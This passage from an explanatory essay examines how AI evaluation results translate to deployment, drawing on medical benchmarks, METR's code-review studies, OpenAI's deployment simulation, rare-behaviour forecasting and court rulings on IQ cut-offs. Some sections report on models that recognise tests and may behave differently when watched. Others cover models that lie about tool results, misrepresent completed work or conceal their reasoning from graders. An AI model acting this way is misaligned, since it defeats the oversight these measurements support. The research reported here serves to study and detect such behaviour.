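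The largest drop in accuracy in this literature comes from medicine. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong with a patient. The models alone named the right condition 95% of the time when given complete descriptions written by doctors, but people using the models got it right 34% of the time, no better than people without them.

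Raman and colleagues propose splitting a gap like this into the contributions of separate assumptions:

deployment performance − test performance = Σ Γₐ,

where Γₐ is the change that comes from dropping assumption a. *Task assumptions* are about the conversations, so a developer can test them by collecting realistic ones. *Outcome assumptions* are about what happens outside the conversation, such as whether patients follow the advice, and testing them takes behavioural studies or trials. For the trial, they dropped the assumptions in this order:

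| Setting | Correct | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor-written description, one message | 95% | |
| Patient-written description, one message | 83% | −12 points |
| Patient-written, conversation of several messages | 64% | −19 points |
| Real users making the final decision | 34% | −30 points |

On these figures, a better benchmark could have revealed about half of the gap in advance. Raman and colleagues warn that the split depends on the order of the steps. If each change cuts the success rate by the same proportion regardless of order, moving to longer conversations first would lower the rate by 22 points and then switching to patient-written descriptions would lower it by only 9, for the same total of 31. They treat the numbers as a rough guide to which assumptions to test first and don't expect them to apply to other products.

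The last 30 points are a remainder, so they include both people ignoring good advice and anything the first two steps failed to capture. The score fell less, from 56% to 44%, when the question was what the patient should do, such as stay at home or go to hospital.

The support company's first step would take little effort. It could collect a few hundred real customer messages, run the agent on them and compare the results with the test. It would still be making an outcome assumption, that customers then follow the agent's instructions correctly, which it can check only by following up with them.

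### When success means something else

Automatic tests may accept work that the eventual user would reject, even when the task is the same in testing and deployment. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to use. Even the four that had passed the tests would have needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work each, mostly for missing tests, documentation and formatting. The sample was tiny, and the reviewers weren't the people who run the projects.

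METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) corrected both weaknesses. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

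After this adjustment, approval rates were on average 24 points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers rejected some changes over style, but found that others didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

METR's intervals leave out the uncertainty in the adjustment itself. With only 47 human changes, the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. A rate of 55% would turn the 34% into 62%, and a rate of 81% would turn it into 42%. METR also found signs that approval was improving more slowly than test scores, but the evidence was weaker when METR looked only at the leading models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed since.

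The models had one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise after feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. But the gap between test scores and acceptable work does apply to forecasts of what happens on the first attempt.

Hiding who wrote the code made the comparison fairer but less like deployment. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 86% of reviewers said they would accept tidied-up code that had passed its tests without asking for an explanation if a human had done the tidying, compared with 74% if an AI had. For added tests, the figures were 80% and 62%. These are stated intentions, but they suggest that approval rates in deployment could be lower than METR's.

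Real decisions to accept or reject code are also a noisy measure of its quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which examined 717 AI-written changes by hand, points out that a project may reject a change for reasons unrelated to the code. Of the accepted changes, 15.4% had needed explicit involvement from a reviewer.

Reweighting can't correct for a new definition of success, because the old verdicts don't record whether a conversation meets the new standard. The company needs people to grade a sample of the same conversations by the new standard. It can then combine their labels with the old grader's verdicts, using the methods for correcting grading errors. It can't use a conversion factor from another model, because models fail in different ways. In METR's study, for example, GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

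### When the model notices the test

Evaluation awareness produces a bias that no number of extra items can reduce. If the agent recognises a share a of the test conversations, the test will on average show

observed rate = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't).

Suppose the model recognises 40% of the test conversations as tests and never invents a policy in those, but invents one in 1% of the rest. The observed rate is then 0.6%. If the model never takes a deployment conversation for a test, the true rate in deployment is 1%. As with the lenient grader, a larger test would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. With 100,000 conversations, the interval would run from 0.55% to 0.65%.

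Models can often tell tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets and asked which came from tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, and both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats. A model that can pick out tests when asked may not notice them unprompted, and noticing a test may not change what it does. However, METR reported in its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 that models are becoming more aware of being tested.

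The bias could be in either direction. A model that classifies a conversation as a probable test may behave well because tests are likely to be monitored, or badly because a test is unlikely to hurt anyone. The company could examine the second possibility by replaying conversations in which the agent invented a policy, but telling it that the customer is a real person.

If the agent invented policies just as often in the replays, that would be evidence against the idea that it did so only because it thought the customer was fake. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because the agent might not believe what it was told. Similarly, if a newer version invented fewer policies but remarked more often that it was in a test, the lower rate could reflect better behaviour, more awareness of being tested, or both, so it would be a risky basis for a forecast.

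Counting only the conversations in which the agent shows no sign of suspicion is an imperfect correction, because an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it. The conversations the agent takes to be real are also probably less contrived, and may be less tempting. If the agent recognises every test conversation, there are none left to count, and the company is in the same position as with the customers' photos.

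Evaluators can measure how recognisable a test is by mixing test conversations with real ones and asking the agent to sort them, as Needham and colleagues did. An AUC close to 1 would mean that the agent can tell them apart and the test needs more realistic material. This is one reason to simulate deployment before release, as OpenAI has done. An AUC close to 0.5, which is no better than chance, would be reassuring only if the agent was trying to sort them correctly.

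## Forecasts of deployment behaviour checked against outcomes

Developers seldom publish a numerical forecast of how a new model will behave and then check it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, July 2026) does both for models in the GPT-5 series.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Their method, *deployment simulation*, uses recent real conversations in place of invented test tasks. The support company could apply it to its new agent in five steps:

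1. Draw a random sample of customers' messages from last quarter, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Delete the old agent's reply and have the new agent write one.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, such as inventing a returns policy, and grade the new replies. The share that the grader flags is the forecast, which the company records and leaves alone.
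5. After release, grade a sample of real conversations with the same procedure and compare the two rates.

A grader that misses half of all invented policies will do so in both samples. A close match between forecast and outcome therefore shows that the company can forecast its grader's counts, but those counts may still need correcting for grading errors.

The replay also places the new agent in conversations that the old agent helped to shape, so it won't show whether the new agent would have upset customers earlier on. In preliminary experiments at OpenAI, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

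The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. GPT-5 graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

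For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered three hypotheses in advance:

- The simulation would forecast better than assuming that each rate stays where it was for the previous model.
- It would forecast better than OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

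The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results for GPT-5.4 are based on these later forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How to score a forecast of a rate

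*Multiplicative error* is the larger of the forecast and observed rates divided by the smaller. If a developer forecasts 10 cases per 100,000 and observes 20, the multiplicative error is 2. If it forecasts 300 for another behaviour and observes 310, the error is 1.03. The first forecast is much worse, although both are off by 10 cases per 100,000. To avoid dividing by zero, Williams and colleagues calculated each rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of cases in N replies.

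Multiplicative error counts every category equally, however few cases it has. For the hypothesis tests, they used the *negative log-likelihood* per reply instead:

loss = −[r ln f + (1 − r) ln(1 − f)],

where f is the forecast and r the observed rate. The loss is lowest when f equals r. For small rates, a wrong forecast exceeds that minimum by about r ln(r/f) + f − r, so errors on common behaviours cost more. For example, the simulation forecast 127 cases of fabricated facts per 100,000 replies, and the graders found 322, a multiplicative error of 2.5. That adds about 105 to the loss, in units of 1/100,000. For a rarer behaviour the forecast was 1.7 and the outcome 35.2, an error of 21, which adds only about 73. A developer worried about rare but serious harms shouldn't rely on this score alone.

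Forecasts should also be calibrated. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low, 7 were too high and one was exact. The geometric mean of the ratio of forecast to outcome was 0.68, so the simulation tended to underestimate misbehaviour, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

Whichever score is used, a forecast needs to beat a simple baseline. One such baseline is to assume the new model will have the same rates as the previous one. This takes no effort and is hard to beat, because many rates barely change between releases.

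### A high correlation and no overall gain

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the outcome. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a general audience, reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5, with the largest errors about ten times bigger.

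Even so, the simulation didn't beat the previous model's rates for GPT-5.4. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. Five of the categories show why the result was mixed (cases per 100,000 replies):

| Behaviour | Previous model | Simulation | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
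| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation caught the threefold rise in lying about tools, but its large misses on the last two behaviours cancelled that gain.

To test the difference, the researchers asked how often chance alone would favour the simulation at least this much. If neither method were better, each category's difference in loss could equally well have had the opposite sign. They tried all roughly one million combinations of signs, and 66% favoured the simulation at least as much as the real result (p = 0.66).

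The correlation of 0.91 is compatible with this because the 20 behaviours differ so much in how common they are. Observed rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000, and any forecast that puts the common behaviours high and the rare ones low will correlate strongly with the outcomes. On the published GPT-5.4 figures, the log-scale correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates, and the median errors are both roughly 1.5. A correlation across categories is therefore weak evidence that a developer can forecast *changes*, as it needs to for a new release.

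The simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The result in the first group is weaker evidence for the simulation than it appears, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 there, and nobody knows beforehand which categories will be in that group.

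Forecasts of direction are a fairer test of whether the simulation can detect change. Among forbidden-content categories that changed by at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where the hard prompts had produced no unsafe replies from any of the models. Without extremism, the simulation has a small lead, with 9 of 10 correct against 7 of 10.

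The direction forecasts compare a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so an error common to both cancels. The same idea could improve the rate forecasts:

forecast = old model's real rate × (new model's simulated rate / old model's simulated rate).

For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for the old model and 36.5 for the new one, and the old model's real rate was 56.0. The formula therefore forecasts 56.0 × 36.5/37.6 = 54.4 for the new model, much closer to the observed 63.4 than the simulated 36.5. Over the nine categories with published figures for both simulations, the geometric mean error is about 1.4 for the formula, 1.5 for the simulation and 1.6 for the old model's real rates. Nobody registered this forecast in advance, and nine categories are too few to establish which method is most accurate, but the formula would be easy to test on the next release.

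The simulation's rate estimates were more accurate than those based on Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation of their second hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. With their original forecasts, made before the release, p was 0.13.

An automated search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, so the third hypothesis held. A behaviour at the threshold rate would occur about 20 times in that sample, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The conclusion also assumes that the search finds every behaviour that occurs ten times or more. The only evidence given for this assumption is one behaviour, new in GPT-5.1, that the search would have found before release.

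### The largest miss

That behaviour was *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It was also the simulation's worst failure for GPT-5.4. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. It had predicted a sixfold fall from the previous model's rate, but the rate tripled.

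To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied in conversations from its own deployment. This splits the error in two:

forecast / outcome = (reply to old conversations / reply to new conversations) × (reply to new conversations / outcome).

The first ratio shows the effect of a different mix of conversations, and the second shows how far the simulated environment differs from the real one.

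The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. If so, future forecasts should improve, though the researchers have not yet shown this on a new release.

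The mix of conversations also affects misbehaviour rates. Within a single model's deployment, these rates typically varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, though changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of that variation. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, which would also help a support company whose customers ask about different things in December and June.

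### Whether the model could tell

Replaying real conversations should also reduce the bias that comes from a model recognising a test. To measure this recognition in GPT-5.2, the researchers asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment and, as a third measure, for any reasoning about oversight (*metagaming*).

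| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Remarks about an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.8–76% | 0.12% |

According to OpenAI, the classifier's figure for simulated conversations was 5.1%, and the other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations. The classifier relied mostly on obvious cues in the traditional tests, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users informally trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

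This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 treats replayed chats as real. A later model might detect subtler differences, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison for each release.

### Agents, public data and simulated customers

Replaying the support company's conversations is harder because its agent can issue refunds. An untested agent shouldn't send real money, so the replay needs another source for the tools' responses. OpenAI used a language model to generate these responses when it replayed 120,000 records of its own staff using coding agents. A second model was then given a real and a simulated continuation and had to judge which was real. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, where 50% would be chance, once the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network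 services.

The original conversation is less useful when the new model takes very different steps from the old one. The study also gives forecasts for GPT-5.5's use inside OpenAI but no outcomes to compare them with. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document released with the model, again includes estimates of forbidden content on production-like traffic.

Outside researchers don't have access to a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute. They replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats with older models from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For dishonesty and similar behaviours, the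 error rose from 2.5 to 3.1 when the grader couldn't read the model's reasoning, which outsiders usually can't, though that difference could be chance. An outside auditor could use public conversations to spot very large problems, but not to check a developer's forecast closely.

A company can also simulate the customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared failure scores in simulated and real conversations for four versions of a customer-service agent that Nubank, a Brazilian bank, had already deployed. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. The largest gap was for the worst version, which had a failure score of 0.56 in simulated conversations and 0.44 in real ones.

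The correlation was 0.74, but with four versions its 95% interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.99, so the figure is almost uninformative. A simpler simulator, built by prompting a language model directly, ranked the best version worst. The simulated customers also wrote too much, with 15% using at least 200 words, compared with 0.1% of real customers.

The bank then used simulation to choose which changes to try on real customers. In one live trial, replacing the model with a candidate that had passed this screening raised the share of requests solved without human help by 8.8 percentage points. This supports using simulation to find promising candidates, but it doesn't show whether simulation can predict the size of a gain, because nobody had forecast the size of this one before the trial.

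### Behaviour too rare to appear in the sample

OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a sample contains no cases of such a behaviour, it gives only an upper bound on the behaviour's rate, which may be too high to be useful.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from such a sample by measuring each prompt's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a randomly generated reply to it shows the behaviour. Two prompts may both get a harmless reply in a test even if p is one in a hundred for one and one in a billion for the other.

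The method converts each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. It then fits a straight line,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives the score that about one prompt in n will exceed:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

The line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the highest values in large samples. For many distributions, those values follow a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is nearly straight on this scale. A straight line means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

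Suppose the company generates many replies to each of 1,000 messages from angry customers. With only one reply per message, it would probably have found no invented policies. With many, it finds that one message in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing one, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. If p is that chance, −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or to about two thirds of its value, as messages become ten times rarer. If the same ratio holds for two more tenfold steps, −ln p falls to 4.6 × (2/3)² ≈ 2.05, so the worst of 100,000 messages should have about a 13% chance of producing an invented policy.

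Small chances of failure add up over many messages, so the worst message isn't the only concern. If 10,000 messages each have a 0.01% chance of producing an invented policy, the chance of at least one is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts of the probability of one specific harmful sentence were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. The method's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a minority of very large errors must have raised the average. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

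A smaller experiment counted any reply that contained a key piece of the instructions, which is closer to what a developer cares about. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, but it used only 10,000 requests and one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the test and that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Even then, a small test can easily miss a rare kind of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which users try to extract a secret password from a model. Specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test misses them, the line describes only the ordinary attacks, and the forecast is too low.

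They found the same bias with real prompts. For WildChat messages marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that any one message would get a reply beginning with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This result matters more than the average error in the original experiments, because one model wrote all the requests for each substance in those experiments from a single instruction, so the requests probably varied less than real users' messages do.

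Schwarzer and Niekum respond by training the model so that the line fits better. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 in their two main experiments, and also lowered the worst risks. They warn that a model could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply, so developers should check it with measures they didn't train on. They found no such leaks in the password experiments, but the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

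The method also needs accurate values of p, which are expensive to get by generating replies over and over. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, generate k replies from that version, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it:

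estimate of p = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ from the original)/P(xᵢ from the unsafe version).

Here h is 1 if the grader judges reply xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version writes a particular harmful reply 1,000 times as often as the model being tested, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a harmful reply. This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

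The estimates were very sensitive to wording. The model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised that chance to 19%. Testing only one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the risk, much as testing an agent with only one scaffold can give misleading results.

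Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst risk among the other 70% fairly accurately. They split the requests at random, so versions of the same request could end up in both groups, which makes the task easier than forecasting new kinds of request. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which an outside tester usually lacks. They tested it only on single replies from fairly small models.

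### Forecasts from training data

A developer could save time and money by forecasting misbehaviour before it trains the model. Training on data with a narrow flaw, such as flattering business advice, sometimes makes a model misbehave much more broadly. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether anyone can predict this broader misbehaviour by reading the data.

Researchers trained 17 models on 32 data sets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, before and after training. Each forecast was a probability that training would clearly increase one kind of misbehaviour in one model. They developed their forecaster on the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using data sets it hadn't seen.

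Leading language models did poorly when simply asked for a probability, with AUCs of 0.48 to 0.65. The best forecaster, with an AUC of 0.80, used a logistic regression to combine four inputs. Two were a language model's ratings of how consistently the training data encouraged the misbehaviour in question and how strongly the data encouraged misbehaviour in general. The other two were the rate of that misbehaviour in the model before it was trained on the data and how often training had increased that misbehaviour in other models.

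Forecasts of single events need a different score from forecasts of rates. The *Brier score* is the average of (f − y)², where f is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always forecasting 22% would score 0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.172. The regression scored 0.134, about a fifth lower.

Chen and colleagues also gave the same four inputs to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked it for a probability. It ranked the cases almost as well as the regression did, with an AUC of 0.785, but its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than the constant forecast's because its probabilities were poorly calibrated. A developer could use either forecaster to decide which data sets to inspect first, but only the regression's probabilities would be useful for estimating risk.

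The outcomes in this study were answers to multiple-choice questions. Removing the examples the forecaster flagged in a real training set usually reduced the number of misaligned answers, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. Each training set had about 1,000 examples, and the study covered only training on example replies. Training by trial and error, which developers use heavily for agents, may produce different problems.

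### Forecasts nobody has checked

None of these studies compared a forecast with actual harm, such as money a customer lost because of an invented policy. Jones, Angell, Schwarzer and their colleagues checked their rare-event forecasts against larger test sets. Jones and colleagues increased the number of prompts by a factor of at most a thousand. Nobody has compared such a forecast with the failures in billions of real conversations.

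The forecasts OpenAI checked were for successive chat models with similar abilities and users. A model that can do something new, such as make purchases, will get requests that don't appear in old conversations.

The study also couldn't test what happens when a model hides its intentions. Its graders for dishonest behaviour read the model's reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly. If a model concealed its lies equally well in the simulation and after release, the graders would find few lies in either setting, and the forecast would look accurate.

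## Decisions about one case and cut-off scores

A forecast can be accurate across thousands of conversations, but people still have to make decisions about single cases. The support company must decide whether the agent or a person answers the next customer, and a developer must decide whether to release a particular model. Forensic psychologists have argued since 2007 about whether a rate measured in a group applies to an individual member.

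### The dispute over individual risk

Some forensic tests turn a few facts about an offender into a score, sort the scores into categories, and give the share of people in each category who later reoffended. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments*, examined two of these tests, including the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, whose designers had followed patients released from a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario. In the middle category of nine, 35% of 116 people committed another violent offence within ten years.

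Hart and colleagues calculated two intervals for that 35%. For the group, they used the Wilson interval with n = 116 and got 27% to 44%. For an individual, they put n = 1 into the same formula and got 3% to 91%. The individual intervals for the nine categories averaged about 85 percentage points wide and overlapped almost completely. Hart and colleagues concluded that such tests can't estimate one person's risk with any reasonable certainty, and that professionals should use them with great caution or not at all.

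If this argument were sound, it would also apply to the agent. Setting n = 1 would turn its 70% success rate into an interval of 10% to 98% for the next request, no matter how many tasks the company had tested.

Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, replied that the formula is meaningless when used this way. The n in Wilson's formula is the number of people the estimate is based on, and setting it to 1 ignores the other 115. They also asked what "individual risk" could mean when the category is all we know about a person.

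An example from the original paper shows where the argument goes wrong. A player draws one card from an ordinary deck and wins unless it is a diamond. Three quarters of the cards aren't diamonds, so the chance of winning is exactly 75%. Hart and colleagues also give 75%, but they add an interval of 12% to 99% for a single deal. There is no need for an interval, because the probability is known exactly and only the outcome of the deal is uncertain.

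A prediction interval for a single yes-or-no outcome doesn't help either. The outcome can only be 0 or 1, so a 95% interval has to include both unless one of them has a probability of at least 95%. Suppose a program sorted customers' requests into one group that the agent solves 90% of the time and another that it solves 10% of the time. The program would be useful to a support manager, even though the 95% prediction interval for a request in either group runs from 0 to 1.

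In their reply, Hart and colleagues admitted that their use of the formula had conceptual and statistical problems. They blamed the tests' designers, who hadn't used methods, such as logistic regression, that would have allowed a proper calculation. They also argued that anyone who rejects their wide intervals must accept that the precision of individual estimates is unknown or incalculable.

*From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* (Mossman, 2015) describes a later study in which Hart and Cooke used logistic regression with four scores to predict reoffending among 90 sex offenders. Again, the intervals for individuals overlapped almost completely. These intervals do have a clear meaning, because they show how uncertain the estimated probability is for people with a given set of scores. But only 16 of the 90 had reoffended, which is very little data for a model with four predictors. With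 25 times as many offenders, the intervals would be about a fifth as wide, so their width reflects the size of the study and doesn't show that individual prediction is impossible.

The critics are right about the mathematics, but Hart and colleagues are right that people in the same category can differ in risk. A reoffending rate of 35% could come from people who all have a 35% risk, or from an even mix of people at 10% and people at 60%. The group interval doesn't distinguish between these cases. Mossman agrees that other facts about a person can matter, and adds that the reoffending rate for a given score varies from place to place. A parole board should worry more about this variation than about the interval for n = 1.

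### How precise a probability has to be

Mossman explains the use of a group rate with a story about two sisters who bet on pennies drawn from nine jars. A ticket pays $1 if the penny came from the Denver mint. After 111 draws from one jar, one sister estimates that 17% of its pennies are from Denver, so she would pay up to 17 cents for the ticket and sell it for anything more. She can't predict the next penny with any confidence, but she doesn't need to. (Mossman gave the jars the same counts as the categories of the violence scale.)

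The precision an estimate needs depends on the decision. Mossman and Sellke consider a rule that confines people whose risk is above a threshold. If the threshold lies outside the confidence interval for the group's rate, knowing the true rate would probably lead to the same decision. If it lies inside, the decision may be wrong, but it is still sensible to use the best estimate.

Suppose a failed request costs the support company $20 in refunds and lost business, while a request handled by staff costs $5 and always succeeds. The company should use staff whenever the agent's chance of failure is above 5/20, or 25%. The agent failed four of its five disputed refunds, which gives a Wilson interval for the failure rate of 38% to 96%. This estimate is very imprecise, but the whole interval is above 25%, so staff should handle disputed refunds.

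The agent failed 28.7% of the other 195 tasks, with an interval of 23% to 35% if we ignore the task families. This estimate is far more precise, but the interval includes 25%, so the right decision is less clear. If the company has money for more tests and only this decision to make, it should test more ordinary requests.

### One conversation, one deployment, one release

In AI, the "single case" may be a conversation, a deployment or a model release, and the main source of uncertainty differs between them.

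Error in the agent's score accounts for very little of the uncertainty about how one conversation will turn out. A yes-or-no result with a 70% chance of success has a variance of 0.21. The score's standard error is 4.8 percentage points after accounting for task families, which makes up only 0.048², or about 0.002, of that variance. Testing the agent on another thousand tasks would hardly make the next conversation more predictable, unless the new tasks helped the company tell easy requests from hard ones.

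For a deployment of 100,000 requests, by contrast, error in the 70% estimate matters more than chance in the individual outcomes. Chance moves the success rate by only about 0.14 percentage points, but an error in the estimate applies to every request and doesn't average out. The company's forecast for the quarter is therefore about as uncertain as its estimate of the agent's true score, plus any uncertainty from the change of setting.

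A model release is the hardest case because there are few earlier releases to compare it with. Suppose none of a developer's ten previous models caused a serious incident. Even if the new model resembles the old ones, the upper 95% bound on the chance of an incident is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26% per release. Hart and colleagues' pessimism is closer to the truth here, but the reason is that there are only ten earlier models.

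AI testers can run a conversation 100 times from the same starting point, so they can measure differences in risk within a category of requests. This gives them an advantage over a parole board, which can release a prisoner only once and so cannot observe that person's own rate of reoffending.

### An IQ of 70

US courts have had to decide single cases using an IQ score and a fixed cut-off. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disability, and left the states to work out who qualifies. The medical definition requires low intellectual functioning, difficulty with everyday skills, and onset during childhood or adolescence. IQ tests have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the usual boundary for low intellectual functioning, about 70, is two standard deviations below the mean.

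In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), a five-justice majority of the Supreme Court struck down Florida's way of applying that boundary. Florida refused to hear other evidence of disability unless the prisoner had scored 70 or below. The state court admitted scores for Freddie Lee Hall that ranged from 71 to 80. The majority held that an IQ score is best read as a range, for example five points on either side, and that a prisoner whose score falls within the test's margin of error must be allowed to present other evidence, such as problems with everyday skills. The majority did not hold that everyone with a score of 75 is disabled.

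A 95% range of five points either side implies a standard error of about 2.5 points and a reliability of 1 − (2.5/15)², or 0.97. Few AI evaluations are that reliable. Even with a reliability of 0.97, a person with a true score of 68 has a 21% chance of scoring above 70 on one test. Under Florida's rule, that score could have been enough to allow a prisoner's execution if it was the only score available.

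Three years later, in *Moore v. Texas*, a majority of the Court ruled that judges can't use other sources of imprecision to narrow the range set by the test's margin of error. A Texas court had dismissed the lower part of a prisoner's range, partly because he might have been depressed when he took the test.

### Five scores for one man

Neither case settled what courts should do when a person has several scores. Joseph Smith, whom Alabama sentenced to death for a murder in 1997, had five: 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. A federal trial court called his a close case, also considered his everyday skills, and found him intellectually disabled. An appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court took the case, *Hamm, Commissioner, Alabama Department of Corrections v. Smith* (2026), to decide whether and how courts may consider the combined effect of several scores. On 21 May it dismissed the case in one sentence,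 so the ruling in Smith's favour stands. The vote was 5–4, according to The Arc, a disability rights group.

In its brief for the case, the American Psychological Association explains that the average of several low IQ scores, such as Smith's 74.6, is too high to be the best single estimate of a person's IQ (APA, 2025). An IQ score is a person's position relative to other people, and averages of several scores are less spread out across the population than single scores are. Similarly, an athlete who comes second to last in every event of a decathlon will probably come last overall, because the athletes who did worse in one event usually did better in others.

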